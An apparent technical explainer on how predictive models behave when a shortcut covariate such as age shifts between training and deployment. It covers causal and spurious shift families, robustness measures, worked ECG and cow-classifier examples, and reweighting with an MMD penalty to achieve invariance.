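# How robust are predictive models when a shortcut covariate shifts between training and deployment?

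## What is a shortcut covariate, and what can change at deployment?

A predictive model learns from past cases how an outcome Y is related to an input X, then estimates Y for new cases. This works well when the new cases resemble the old ones, but they often differ, for example because a hospital buys new equipment, a clinic opens in another district, or a population ages. A distribution shift is any difference between the source distribution P_s, on which developers train the model, and the target distribution P_t, to which the model is applied.

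Suppose a model is trained to diagnose heart disease (Y) from an electrocardiogram, or ECG (X), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. A quarter of the patients at the training hospital are over 70, but the model is then adopted by a clinic where 70% are. Age is a covariate (V), a recorded variable other than the main input. It raises the risk of heart disease and also affects the ECGs of people with healthy hearts. In *Comparison of Artificial Intelligence–Derived Heart Age with Chronological Age* (2025), a neural network used only ECGs to estimate the ages of patients with no evidence of cardiac disease, with an average error of about five years.

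A diagnostic model can therefore infer age from the trace even if age is not an input. Suppose a trace could belong either to a healthy 75-year-old or to a sick 50-year-old. Which is more likely depends on how many of each the site sees. The model learned these proportions from the hospital's patients, so its estimate is wrong for the clinic.

*Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels* (Makar, Packer and colleagues, 2021) defines shortcuts as features that are easy to represent and predict the label in training, but whose association with the label changes under the relevant shifts. The standard example is an image classifier that recognizes cows by the grass behind them and fails when a cow stands on a beach. Medical imaging researchers often add a condition. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026), for example, describes shortcuts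 as correlations with no causal relation to the target. Grass meets this condition because it has no effect on whether the animal is a cow. Aging does contribute to heart disease, so age doesn't meet it, but a model that infers age from an ECG can fail in the same way.

### Graphs, interventions and the direction of prediction

A causal graph shows each variable as a node and each direct influence as an arrow. Each variable has an assignment, a rule that sets its value from its direct causes plus some independent noise. *Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression* (Pfister, Williams and colleagues, 2019) defines an intervention as replacing one variable's assignment and leaving the others alone. One can represent a shift in a variable V by adding an intervention variable I_V with an arrow into V. If V is age, I_V stands for whatever makes the deployment population older or younger.

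*On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) gives a reason to expect the other assignments to stay the same. It assumes that the mechanism that turns a cause into its effect carries no information about how common the cause is. For example, a heart attack should not affect an 80-year-old's ECG differently just because more of a clinic's patients are 80. The assumption is plausible for physiology but less so for human procedures, which can change at the same time as the patient mix.

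The same paper distinguishes causal prediction, which runs from cause to effect, from anti-causal prediction, which runs from effect to cause. Reading a handwritten digit is anti-causal, because the program infers the writer's intention to write a 7 from the image that intention produced. Diagnosis from an ECG is also anti-causal, since the disease shapes the trace. Prognosis is usually causal, since it predicts a future event from a patient's present characteristics.

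Later arguments also use a few rules for reading dependence off a graph, which *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) sets out. In a chain (I_V → V → Y) or a fork (X ← V → Y), the two outer variables are dependent through that path, and conditioning on the middle variable blocks it. In a collider (V → X ← Y), the path is blocked until one conditions on the middle variable. For example, even if age and disease were unrelated in a population, they would be related among patients with the same abnormal ECG, because old age would account for some of the abnormality and leave less for disease to explain.

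### Two families of shift

*Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness of Diagnostic Models in Healthcare* (Blaas, Goliński et al., 2024) compares two graphs. Both contain the arrows Y → X and V → X, and they differ only in what connects V to Y. A 2023 workshop paper, *Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness in Health* (Blaas, Miller et al.), had already made this comparison.

In the spurious relation, V and Y are correlated but neither causes the other. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, trace such links to two origins. One is confounding, a common cause of both variables. The other is selection: if a data set admits only films with at least 100 reviews, and only excellent horror films collect that many, genre and rating become correlated in the data. A medical example comes from Makar and D'Amour (2022), in *Fairness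 and robustness in anti-causal prediction*, who treat sex as V and pneumonia on a chest X-ray as Y. Every target distribution in this family is a product of three terms:

P_t(X, Y, V) = P_s(Y) · P_t(V | Y) · P_s(X | Y, V)

P_s(X | Y, V) is the distribution of inputs for a given outcome and covariate, for instance X-rays from women with pneumonia. P_s(Y) is the overall share of people who have the disease. Both are the same at deployment as in the source data. Only P_t(V | Y), which gives the proportions of women among the ill and among the healthy, can change.

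In the causal relation, V is a direct cause of Y. Besides age, Blaas and colleagues give the example of body mass index, which can increase the mass of the heart's left ventricle and so lead to left ventricular hypertrophy, a thickening of that chamber's wall. The factorization becomes

P_t(X, Y, V) = P_t(V) · P_s(Y | V) · P_s(X | Y, V)

The input term is the same as before. The risk of disease at each value of the covariate, P_s(Y | V), also stays fixed, but the distribution of the covariate, P_t(V), changes. If the covariate is age, for example, the risk at each age stays the same while the age distribution changes.

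Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of the hospital's younger patients and 30% of those over 70 have the disease, and that a quarter of patients are over 70. The overall rate is then 15%. If a causal shift raises the share of patients over 70 to 70%, the risk within each age group stays the same and the overall rate rises to 24%. Under a spurious shift, the overall rate stays at 15%, but the risk within an age group can take any value. For example, if older people came to make up the same share of the ill as of the healthy, the risk among the over-70s would fall from 30% to 15%. The training distribution P_s is the same in both cases and doesn't determine which factors will stay fixed, so choosing between the two families of shift requires knowledge of the setting or data collected elsewhere.

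The spurious family holds P(Y) fixed partly for convenience. Veitch and colleagues impose this restriction because a change in how common Y is alters a predictor's error even when no spurious link exists, which would make comparisons harder to interpret. Makar and D'Amour note that reweighting the error could remove the restriction. Blaas and colleagues consider it unrealistic in medicine, since an older population should have more heart disease. Makar and D'Amour also assume that V and Y hardly interact in producing X. They note that this assumption fails for ECGs, where heart conditions look very different in children and adults.

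### How the families relate to the usual types of shift

Machine learning textbooks sort shifts by which part of the joint distribution of X and Y changes. The strict definitions in the first three rows below follow *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025).

| Type of shift | What changes | What stays fixed | In the ECG example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(X) | P(Y given X) | Abnormal traces become more common, but each trace implies the same risk as before |
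| Label shift | P(Y) | P(X given Y) | More patients are ill, but the ill and the healthy produce the same range of traces |
| Concept shift | P(Y given X) | P(X) | The same traces arrive, but a given trace implies a different risk |
| Spurious family | P(V given Y) | P(Y) and P(X given Y and V) | The age make-up of the ill and the healthy changes, but not the share who are ill |
| Causal family | P(V) | P(Y given V) and P(X given Y and V) | Patients are older, but each age group has the same risk |

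Definitions of these shifts vary. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) calls any change in P(Y | X) concept shift, whether or not P(X) also changes, and Reddy and colleagues call any change in P(Y) label shift.

If a model receives only the ECG, neither family fits a strict textbook type of shift. In the causal family, P(X), P(Y), P(X | Y) and P(Y | X) can all change at once. In the spurious family, P(Y) stays fixed and the other three can change. If the model also receives age, a causal shift becomes an ordinary covariate shift in the pair (X, V), because P(Y | X, V) stays fixed. Adding age does not simplify the spurious family in this way. If the common cause is an unrecorded confounder U, the fixed relation exists but the data do not contain it.

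### Three meanings of "robust"

No model can withstand every possible change, so a claim of robustness holds only for a particular family of target distributions. Even for a fixed family, researchers use "robustness" to mean at least three different properties.

Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria (2019), in *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions*, call the conditional distribution of Y given some set of inputs stable if it is identical in all environments, meaning hospitals, years or other settings with their own distributions. Their example of instability is a model that predicted death from pneumonia and learned to rate patients with asthma as low-risk. Asthmatics had died less often because the hospital tended to send them straight to intensive care. If the hospital had used the model to decide whom to admit, it would have turned away people who were safe only because of the care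 they received. If the data had also recorded intensive care, the risk of death given intensive care and the other inputs would have been stable under any admission policy.

Makar and colleagues instead look for risk invariance, which means that a predictor has the same expected loss on every target distribution in the family. This condition alone is weak. In the spurious family, a model that ignores the ECG and gives every patient a 15% risk satisfies it, because the share of ill patients never changes. Makar and colleagues therefore look for the risk-invariant predictor with the lowest error. In the causal family, P(Y | X, V) is stable, but a predictor built on it is not necessarily risk-invariant, because its error changes whenever the population shifts towards age groups that are harder to diagnose.

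In the third usage, a predictor is robust if its error on the hardest distribution in the family is as small as possible. *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* (2025) starts from this goal. Veitch and colleagues prove that the best invariant predictor can have a higher worst-case error than one that depends on V, because invariance discards parts of the input that V influences, even where they help in every domain. The best invariant predictor also has the smallest worst-case error if the link between V and the outcome is purely spurious and no value of V occurs with only one outcome. Subbaswamy and colleagues found that stable models guard against the worst case, but unstable ones can do better on average across typical environments.

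Minimizing worst-case error has its own weakness, because it can favor noisier distributions at the expense of others. *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (2022) constructs two distributions with unequal noise. The predictor with the smallest worst-case error concentrates on the noisy one, and on one of the two distributions its error exceeds the best available by 0.21. A predictor that minimizes this excess, known as regret, keeps it to 0.03. For nonlinear regression, *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests* (2025) gives a condition under which minimizing the largest squared error amounts to learning only the noisiest environment's function. The 2022 paper also includes an example where worst-case error arguably picks the better predictor. Still, the most important comparison when reading experiments is between a model's error and the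 lowest error possible, which is what regret measures.

### When accuracy falls, is the model to blame?

*Artificial intelligence in electrocardiogram interpretation for cardiovascular diagnosis and risk prediction*, a systematic review of evidence through May 2026, cites an ECG model with an AUC of 0.99 on its internal test set and 0.97 on patients from Germany. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient with the condition above one without it. We can't tell from these two figures alone whether the model transferred badly or the German patients were harder to diagnose.

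The second explanation can easily arise in the causal family. Suppose the best possible predictor from ECG and age misclassifies 8% of younger patients and 16% of those over 70. Its overall error rate is 10% at the hospital and 13.6% at the clinic. Accuracy is 3.6 points lower at the clinic, but no other predictor with the same inputs could do better there. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) gives a similar formal example, in which P(Y | X) is unchanged but the target population contains more intrinsically uncertain cases.

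Blaas and colleagues use oracle predictors to separate the two explanations. In a simulation, the full target distribution is available, so they can compute P_t(Y | X), the best predictor for the target given the ECG, and compare it with the source predictor P_s(Y | X) on the same target samples. Changes in difficulty affect both predictors, so the difference in their performance, called the robustness gap, is the loss due to the shift. The oracle must have the same inputs as the model under test, so a model that also receives age must be compared with P_t(Y | X, V).

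With real patients, the nearest equivalent is to refit the model on target data. Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg (2016), in *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models*, did this for a model of death within six months of a brain injury. The model had an AUC of 0.71 in the trial it was trained on. In one other study the AUC fell to 0.68 and refitting did not improve it, so the drop occurred because the patients there were harder to tell apart. In another the AUC rose to 0.72, but the refitted model reached 0.79, so the original model still performed worse than it could have on those patients.

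The gap also depends on the measure. In one of the same paper's simulations, a single predictor's effect weakened while the patients became more varied, and the AUC stayed at 0.92 for both the old model and the refitted one. With only one predictor, refitting cannot change the order in which the model ranks patients. But the old model's probabilities had become too extreme, which is a failure of calibration, the match between predicted and actual rates. Van Amsterdam (2024), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, shows that AUC holds but calibration does not under pure label shift, the simplest anti-causal case, and that a well-calibrated model stays calibrated but its AUC generally changes under covariate shift in causal prediction. An ECG model without age has neither guarantee, because P(X | Y) and P(Y | X) can change together in both of Blaas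 and colleagues' families.

Other methods split the performance drop by cause. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, attribute parts of it to harder but familiar examples, to a changed relation between features and outcome, and to examples that were rare or absent in training. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) first splits the drop into covariate and outcome shift, then looks for the subgroups where performance drops most. Neither split measures the robustness gap. If outcomes become noisier, the part attributed to outcome shift grows, even though an oracle would also perform worse.

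A small gap doesn't prove that a model is good. *ControlledShifts* (2026), which studies models that forecast the paths of road users, points out that a weak predictor may degrade little because it already performed poorly before the shift. The paper therefore reports quality against a naive baseline separately from stability under shift.

Developers who expect V to shift have four main options. They can leave V out and predict from X alone. They can give V to the model as an additional input. They can train the model to be invariant, so that its output, or the relationship between its output and Y, does not vary with V. Or they can adjust for V as a confounder by making a prediction for each value of V and averaging these predictions over the same fixed distribution of V for every patient, regardless of what the patient's X indicates about V.

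## Should the covariate be left out or given to the model?

Developers of diagnostic models usually leave the covariate V out. Blaas and colleagues cite many studies that predict heart disease from the ECG alone, even though age, sex or body mass index was available, and note that many researchers give no reason for leaving these out. If V is a cause of the outcome, as age is of heart disease, leaving it out makes the model fragile. If the relation is spurious, leaving V out may have no effect, because the model can recover it from X.

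### Why a model that receives V withstands a causal shift

In the causal family, the distribution of the covariate, P_t(V), changes, but P(Y | V) and P(X | Y, V) do not. Blaas and colleagues prove that P(Y | X, V) then stays the same too. Their proof starts by working out how common an input x is among patients with covariate value v, adding up the ill and the healthy:

P_t(x | v) = Σ_y P_t(x | y, v) · P_t(y | v) = Σ_y P_s(x | y, v) · P_s(y | v) = P_s(x | v)

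Both factors in the sum are the same at the source and the target, so P(x | v) is too. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of the outcome:

P_t(y | x, v) = P_t(x | y, v) · P_t(y | v) / P_t(x | v) = P_s(x | y, v) · P_s(y | v) / P_s(x | v) = P_s(y | x, v)

The age distribution P_t(V) does not appear in this formula. Once a doctor knows that a patient is 75, the number of other 75-year-olds who attend the clinic makes no difference.

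A model without V has to average over the ages that the patient might have:

P_t(y | x) = Σ_v P(y | x, v) · P_t(v | x)

The first factor is the stable one. The second, P_t(v | x) = P(x | v) · P_t(v) / P_t(x), is the age distribution among patients with this input, and it contains P_t(v). If V has only two values, 0 and 1, the resulting error has a simple form:

P_t(y | x) − P_s(y | x) = [P(y | x, V=1) − P(y | x, V=0)] · [P_t(V=1 | x) − P_s(V=1 | x)]

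The model without V is therefore safe in two special cases, both of which Blaas and colleagues mention. The first bracket is zero if V adds nothing to what X already shows about the outcome. The second bracket is zero if X reveals V exactly, because the patient mix then has no influence on the guess about V. In the causal family, it therefore helps if the model can read age off the ECG, and problems arise when the ECG leaves the patient's age uncertain.

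### A screening example

Consider a screening test that is either positive (X = 1) or negative (X = 0). The disease affects 10% of young patients and 50% of old ones. The test detects 80% of cases among the young and 90% among the old, but it also gives false positives to 10% of healthy young people and 30% of healthy old people. A hospital where 20% of patients are old trains a model on its records, and a clinic where 80% are old then adopts the model. For every 1,000 patients, the two sites would see these numbers:

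| | Hospital, young | Hospital, old | Clinic, young | Clinic, old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 800 | 200 | 200 | 800 |
| Positive and ill | 64 | 90 | 16 | 360 |
| Positive but healthy | 72 | 30 | 18 | 120 |
| Share of positives who are ill | 47% | 75% | 47% | 75% |

Within each age group, a positive result means the same risk at both sites. If age is left out, it means a 60% risk at the hospital (154 of 256 positives) and a 73% risk at the clinic (376 of 514). The formula above gives the same difference. Among positives, the risk is 28 points higher in the old than in the young, and the share of old patients rises from 47% at the hospital to 93% at the clinic, so the product is 13 points.

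Accuracy would not reveal this error. If the model labels a patient as ill whenever the estimated risk is above 50%, it labels everyone who tests positive as ill and everyone who tests negative as healthy at both sites. An oracle with the same input would do the same, so the robustness gap is zero even though accuracy drops from 87% to 82%.

The error matters once doctors act on the probability itself. After a negative test, the risk is 3.5% at the hospital and 9.1% at the clinic. If doctors re-examine everyone whose estimated risk is above 5% and use the hospital's model, they will clear all 486 patients who test negative at the clinic, 44 of whom are ill. With a model that receives age, they would re-examine the old patients (12.5% risk) and clear the young ones (2.4%).

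Correcting only for the rise in the disease rate from 18% to 42%, as a pure label shift correction does, doesn't solve the problem either. It would raise the estimated probability of disease after a positive test from 60% to 83%, well above the true 73%, because it doesn't account for the test giving more false positives in an older population.

### Reading the answer off a graph

The same result follows from the causal graph, without algebra. A set of variables d-separates two others if conditioning on it blocks every path between them. Pfister and colleagues call a set of predictors intervention stable if it d-separates Y from every intervention variable. They prove that the expected value of Y given a stable set is the same in every environment, provided that the graph has no loops and is the same in all environments, and that no intervention acts directly on Y.

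In the causal family, two paths connect the intervention variable I_V to Y, I_V → V → Y and I_V → V → X ← Y. Conditioning on V blocks both, whether or not the model also uses X. Without conditioning on V, the first path stays open.

In the spurious family, an unrecorded common cause U links V to Y, so the paths from I_V to Y are I_V → V ← U → Y and I_V → V → X ← Y. The first has a collider at V and the second has one at X, so both are blocked if the model uses neither variable. Conditioning on V opens the first path. Conditioning on X opens both, because X is the collider on the second path and an effect of V, and conditioning on an effect of a collider also opens the path.

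| Inputs to the model | Causal family | Spurious family |
|---|---|---|
| None (predict the overall rate) | Unstable | Stable |
| X only | Unstable | Unstable |
| V only | Stable | Unstable |
| X and V | Stable | Unstable |

In the causal family, developers can choose between using V alone and using both X and V. Pfister and colleagues define the stable blanket as the set containing the causes of Y, the effects of Y that no intervention disturbs, and the other causes of those effects. They prove that predicting from this set gives the lowest squared error of any set that generalizes. Here the stable blanket contains both X and V.

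In the spurious family, the only stable choice is to ignore all the patient's data. Subbaswamy and colleagues reach the same result for a model that diagnoses pneumonia from a chest X-ray and its style, such as its coloring and any text on it. Hospital departments differ in their style preferences, and the data do not record the department. Conditioning on either the X-ray or the style activates the path through the department, so the only stable distribution that conditioning can give is the overall rate of pneumonia.

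*Stable Blanket with Hidden Variables and Cycles* (Xiang, 2026) extends this theory to graphs with hidden variables and feedback loops. When some variables are hidden, no intervention may act directly on Y or on any variable that shares a hidden cause with Y, whether the two share it themselves or are linked through a chain of such variables. The spurious family violates this condition because V shares the cause U with Y and the shift acts on V. Xiang also shows that a stable set can sometimes exist under weaker conditions, but not every graph has one.

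### Several covariates

Blaas and colleagues note that their proof works for any finite number of covariates, as long as each causes both Y and X. The covariates can be related to one another in any way, and these relations can change. For example, a model that receives age and body mass index is stable even if the target population is older and heavier, and its weight varies differently with age.

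Leaving out one of the covariates brings back the averaging problem. A model given the ECG and age but not body mass index averages over the possible body mass indexes of patients that age. If the distribution of body mass index within each age group is the same at both sites, this average doesn't change and age alone is enough. But if 60-year-olds have a higher body mass index at the clinic than at the hospital, the prediction for a 60-year-old is off.

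Not every recorded variable should be given to a model. Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, discuss a model that predicts whether a patient will have severe dementia in two years. The data include whether the patient takes donepezil, a drug for the symptoms of Alzheimer's disease. Some clinics prescribe it only when symptoms are advanced, so a prescription there is a sign that severe dementia is close. At a clinic that prescribes early, the same prescription indicates a much lower risk. A prescription is informative at both kinds of clinic, but what it indicates depends on the clinic's prescribing policy.

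A toy model from Pfister and colleagues makes it possible to calculate when such a covariate does more harm than good. In this model X causes Y, and V is an effect of Y that an intervention I can shift:

Y = X + noise, V = Y + I + noise

Each noise term has a variance of 1. If I is zero throughout training, ordinary regression gives X and V a weight of one half each, and its squared error is 0.5, compared with 1 using X alone. If I takes the value c at deployment, the error of the model with V becomes 0.5 + c²/4, while the error of the model without it stays at 1. Including V therefore still reduces error for shifts smaller than about 1.4 standard deviations of the noise, but at c = 4 the model with V has an error of 4.5. Leaving out an unstable covariate protects against large shifts but increases error when the shift is small, so the choice depends on how large a shift the developers expect.

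### What conditioning on V requires

The proof for the causal family compares P_s(Y | X, V) with P_t(Y | X, V), which makes sense only for values of V that occur in both populations. If the hospital never treated anyone over 90, the model's prediction for a 95-year-old is an extrapolation. Overlap in V is enough because P(X | V) is the same at both sites, so any input that can occur among the clinic's 80-year-olds could also have occurred among the hospital's.

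The mechanisms also have to stay the same, including the ways in which staff measure and define things. Butler and colleagues give several examples of how they can change:

- Two hospitals use different monitors, so the same patient produces different data. This changes P(X | Y, V), and the remedy is to calibrate the measurements.
- A developer trains a model on body mass index as measured in a clinic, but users at deployment supply their own, less accurate figures. The covariate then has the same name but a different meaning.
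- Medical bodies revise the definition of a disease, as they did for sepsis, which changes who counts as ill.

New equipment also appears in the graph, as an intervention with an arrow into X. Conditioning on X then opens a path from that intervention to Y, so the pair of X and V is no longer stable, although V alone still is.

An unrecorded cause of the outcome can break stability even if every mechanism stays the same, as *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (2026) points out. Suppose that the 50% risk among old patients in the screening example is an average over smokers, who make up a third of them and have a 70% risk, and non-smokers, who have a 40% risk. If two thirds of old patients at the clinic smoke, the average risk there is 60%. Provided that smoking doesn't affect the test, an old patient at the clinic with a positive result has an 82% risk, but a model that receives age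 and not smoking would still predict 75%.

Finally, the model has to learn how the outcome depends on V, and values of V that are common in deployment may be rare in the training data. If only 1% of the hospital's 1,000 patients were old, about six old patients would test positive. An estimate of their risk would have a standard error of about 18 percentage points, and the clinic would apply it to almost half of its patients. Blaas and colleagues caution that their theory describes exact distributions and that the guarantee may not hold for a model trained on a finite sample.

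How developers feed V into the model also matters. In the screening example, a positive rather than a negative result multiplies the odds of disease by 36 in the young but by only 21 in the old. A model that can only add a fixed amount to the log-odds for age cannot represent this difference. Attaching age just before a network's final linear layer has this limitation, and Blaas and colleagues found that it worked less well in their ECG network than FiLM, a method that uses the covariate to rescale and shift the network's internal features.

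### When the input already contains the shortcut

In the spurious family, conditioning on V doesn't help, because the proof requires P(Y | V) to stay fixed and in this family it changes. Leaving V out may not help either.

In a version of the cow classifier example from the previous section, half of the images show cows (Y = 1) and half show camels. Each image contains a visible sign of the animal, A, such as the shape of its body, which a classifier reads correctly 80% of the time. It also contains a background, B, which shows whether the location is grass or sand. The recorded covariate V is this location, so B and V are always equal. The location matches the animal (cows on grass, camels on sand) in 90% of training images but only 10% of deployment images. For a given animal, A and V are independent.

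The best predictor for the source distribution weighs the two clues by their reliability. The shape of the body changes the odds by a factor of 4 and the background by a factor of 9, so the predictor follows the background even when the two disagree. If the body looks like a camel's but the background is grass, it estimates a 69% chance of a cow. At deployment the true chance is under 3%, and the predictor's overall accuracy falls from 90% to 10%. An oracle trained on the target distribution would learn to predict the opposite of what the background suggests and get 90% right, so the robustness gap is 80 percentage points. A predictor that used only the shape would get 80% right on both distributions.

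Adding V to the inputs changes none of these numbers, because the image already shows the location and so P(Y | X, V) equals P(Y | X). For the same reason, deleting the location column from the data does not change what the model can learn.

Leaving V out does help if X contains only weak information about it. Suppose the background were blurry and showed the location correctly 80% of the time. It would then match the animal in only 74% of training images, making it less reliable than the shape, so the best predictor from the image would follow the shape and keep its 80% accuracy at deployment. If the developer then added the exact location as an input, the predictor would follow the location again, and accuracy would fall to 10%. In this example, leaving V out prevents that drop as long as the image shows the location correctly less than 87.5% of the time.

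It therefore matters how much information about V a real input carries, and medical data often carry a great deal. Blaas and colleagues trained a model to estimate age from the ECGs in PTB-XL, a public data set, and it explained up to 64% of the variation in age. Sharma (2026), in *Shortcut or Overlap?*, studied foundation models for medical images, which are large pretrained networks that turn an image into numerical features. Linear models could tell a patient's sex from the features of a chest X-ray almost perfectly, with an AUC of at least 0.99, and explained 68% to 85% of the variation in age. They did less well on retinal photographs, with an AUC of 0.61 to 0.73 for sex, and explained 8% to 65% of the variation in age.

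A disease classifier may not use a patient's age even if its features contain it. To test this, Sharma removed the directions for age and sex from the features and retrained the classifier, which had never received either as a separate input. The AUC fell in all 12 combinations of model and diagnostic task, by as much as 0.09. The AUC could also fall if the disease changed an image in the same way as aging does. Sharma therefore repeated the test on pairs of ill and healthy patients of similar age and, where the data allowed it, the same sex. In these pairs, age and sex no longer predict the disease, and removing them lowered the AUC by no more than 0.005, the smallest effect the test could detect. So the classifiers had used age and sex mostly because these predicted the disease in the training sample.

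The amount of information about V in a model's features was a poor guide to how much the classifier relied on V. On one glaucoma data set, the model whose features contained the least information about age lost the most accuracy when Sharma removed age and sex.

Text can leak a covariate too. Veitch and colleagues consider a model that predicts a film's star rating from a written review. In their example, an actor's name has no effect on the rating but is a proxy for the film's genre. If fans of romantic comedies rate films more generously than fans of horror films, the model can learn to use the name to predict the rating, even though genre is not one of its inputs.

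V is harder to remove from inputs such as images than from a table. After Sharma erased age and sex from the features of retinal photographs, linear classifiers could no longer recover either, but a small neural network could still recover age. On the larger retinal data set, with features from one of the models, the network's AUC for whether a patient was over 60 was 0.722 before the erasure and 0.715 or 0.721 afterwards, depending on the erasure method.

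### Does longer training remove a shortcut?

Because shortcuts are easy to learn, a model might rely on one early in training and stop using it later. *Intervention, Not Shared Latents* (Xu, Zeng and Paisley, 2026) tested this in a simulation of a model that predicts the sound of a video.

The video is a vector of 32 numbers, and the sound is a vector of 16. One of eight possible events determines the sound, together with the distance to the source, which the model also receives. The covariate V is one of eight possible appearances, which have no effect on the sound. The vector for the video contains a trace of both the event and the appearance, but the researchers made the event's signal weaker, so that the appearance was easier to learn. In training, the appearance matched the event with a set probability and was random otherwise. In the test it was always random. The table shows the squared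 error on the test data, with one column for each probability of a match in training:

| Length of training | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 steps | 0.0033 | 0.0049 | 0.0099 | 0.0519 | 0.1046 |
| 1,500 steps | 0.0018 | 0.0021 | 0.0028 | 0.0216 | 0.1131 |
| 6,000 steps | 0.0010 | 0.0011 | 0.0012 | 0.0015 | 0.1320 |

At a strength of 0.95 or less, longer training removed the shortcut and brought the error close to the roughly 0.001 that such models reach on data like their training data. At 0.99, longer training nearly removed the shortcut but took many more steps. With a perfect match, longer training increased the error.

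Xu and colleagues explain why a perfect match between appearance and event is different. If the two always match, a model that uses the appearance and one that uses the event make the same predictions on every training example. They therefore have the same training error, and training for longer does not change this. Once some examples break the pattern, the model that uses the event has a lower error, and training slowly moves towards it.

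In the cow example, by contrast, even the best possible source predictor relied on the background, which matched the animal only 90% of the time, because the other evidence was weaker. Body shape was wrong 20% of the time, so the background remained useful no matter how much data the model had. In the simulation, the video contains enough information to identify the event almost exactly, and once the event is known, the appearance adds nothing. Longer training brings a model closer to the best source predictor, so it removes a shortcut only if that predictor doesn't use it. Developers can't count on this in medicine, where a single test rarely settles a diagnosis.

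A larger network didn't help in the perfect case. Xu and colleagues increased the number of parameters about 400-fold, from 2,700 to 1.1 million, and the test error stayed between roughly 0.17 and 0.18. When they strengthened the event's trace in the video 20-fold, the error fell from 0.263 to 0.003, even though the appearance still matched the event in every training example. The model could fit the training data equally well using the appearance or the trace, and it tended to learn whichever was easier.

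The researchers also ran a version in which only some of the eight events ever had a different appearance in training. The test error was 0.0012 for those events and 0.049, about 40 times as high, for the others. So even when a data set contains many examples that break a shortcut, a model can still rely on the shortcut for an outcome that has no such examples.

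## How does a model become invariant to a recorded shortcut?

A recorded covariate can serve as a label during training. Neither adding the location as an input nor leaving it out helped the cow classifier, but a developer who knows which images show grass can train the model to ignore the grass. The finished model then needs only the image. Makar and colleagues posted a method of this kind in 2021 and published the final version in 2022. It weights the training examples and adds a penalty on the model's internal features.

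The method assumes that V and Y are both binary and that their relation is spurious. It also assumes that Y affects the input only through A, a part of the input that the model can recover from X. In the cow example, A is the shape of the animal's body.

### Weighting the examples

The unconfounded distribution P° belongs to the spurious family but has no shortcut. It differs from the source only in that P°(V | Y) = P_s(V), which makes V and Y independent. Makar and colleagues prove that the best predictor under P° uses only A, because the background no longer helps identify the animal. They also prove that a predictor that uses only A has the same risk on every distribution in the family. The best predictor under P° therefore has the lowest error of any risk-invariant predictor.

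Developers have data from P_s, not from P°, but they can make the one resemble the other by giving each example a weight:

u(y, v) = P_s(y) · P_s(v) / P_s(y, v)

The numerator is how common the combination would be if V and Y were independent, and the denominator is how common it actually is. For 1,000 training images in the cow example, where the background matches the animal 90% of the time, the weights are:

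| | Images | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 450 | 0.56 | 250 |
| Camel on sand | 450 | 0.56 | 250 |
| Cow on sand | 50 | 5 | 250 |
| Camel on grass | 50 | 5 | 250 |

In the weighted data, grass is as common behind camels as behind cows. The background, which used to change the odds by a factor of 9, no longer changes them, while body shape still changes them by a factor of 4. The best predictor therefore uses only body shape and is 80% accurate both before and after the shift. Ordinary training gave 90% accuracy before the shift and 10% after. The invariant predictor is thus 10 points less accurate than ordinary training on the source distribution, and it is also 10 points less accurate than the oracle at deployment.

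Weighting makes the data less informative, because 100 of the 1,000 images now carry half of the total weight. By the usual formula, the effective sample size is about 360 equally weighted images. It would be only about 40 if the background matched the animal 99% of the time. With a perfect match, two of the four combinations of V and Y would be missing and their weights would be undefined. The method therefore requires every combination to occur in the training data, a condition called overlap.

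### Penalizing the difference that remains

The weights alone would remove the shortcut if data were unlimited, but with limited data they produce a predictor that varies a lot from sample to sample. Makar and colleagues add a penalty to reduce this variation. They split the model into a representation φ(X), the features a network computes from the input, and a final classifier h that turns these features into a prediction. Under P°, A is independent of V, so a representation that contains only A should have the same distribution on grass as on sand.

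The penalty measures the difference between these two distributions with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Makar and colleagues define it for two distributions P and Q and a class of functions Ω:

MMD(P, Q) = sup over ω in Ω of [ E_P ω(Z) − E_Q ω(Z) ]

Each function ω assigns a number to a representation, and the MMD is the largest difference in average value between the two distributions, over all functions in the class. Makar and colleagues use a class of smooth functions rich enough that the MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

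In practice, a kernel k replaces the search through the functions. It gives the similarity of two representations, from 1 for identical ones to nearly 0 for very different ones. The squared MMD is the average similarity within the V = 0 group, plus the average within the V = 1 group, minus twice the average between the groups. Suppose, for simplicity, that the kernel is 1 for identical representations and 0 for all others. A representation that encoded only the background would have a squared MMD of 1 + 1 − 0 = 2. In the weighted data, half of the animals on each background look like cows, so a representation that encoded only the body shape would have a squared MMD of 0.5 + 0.5 − 2 · 0.5 = 0.

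The full objective adds the penalty to the weighted prediction error:

minimize over h and φ: Σ_i u_i · ℓ(h(φ(x_i)), y_i) + α · MMD²(φ given V = 0, φ given V = 1)

Here ℓ is the logistic loss, α sets the strength of the penalty, and the MMD uses the same weights u. Without the weights, the penalty would discourage the use of legitimate evidence. In the unweighted cow data, 74% of the animals on grass look like cows but only 26% of those on sand do, so a representation of body shape alone would score 0.46 instead of 0. Makar and colleagues prove more generally, for linear models, that a strict unweighted penalty on correlated data excludes the best risk-invariant predictor, so developers have to trade accuracy against invariance. On P°, the penalty excludes only predictors that depend on V.

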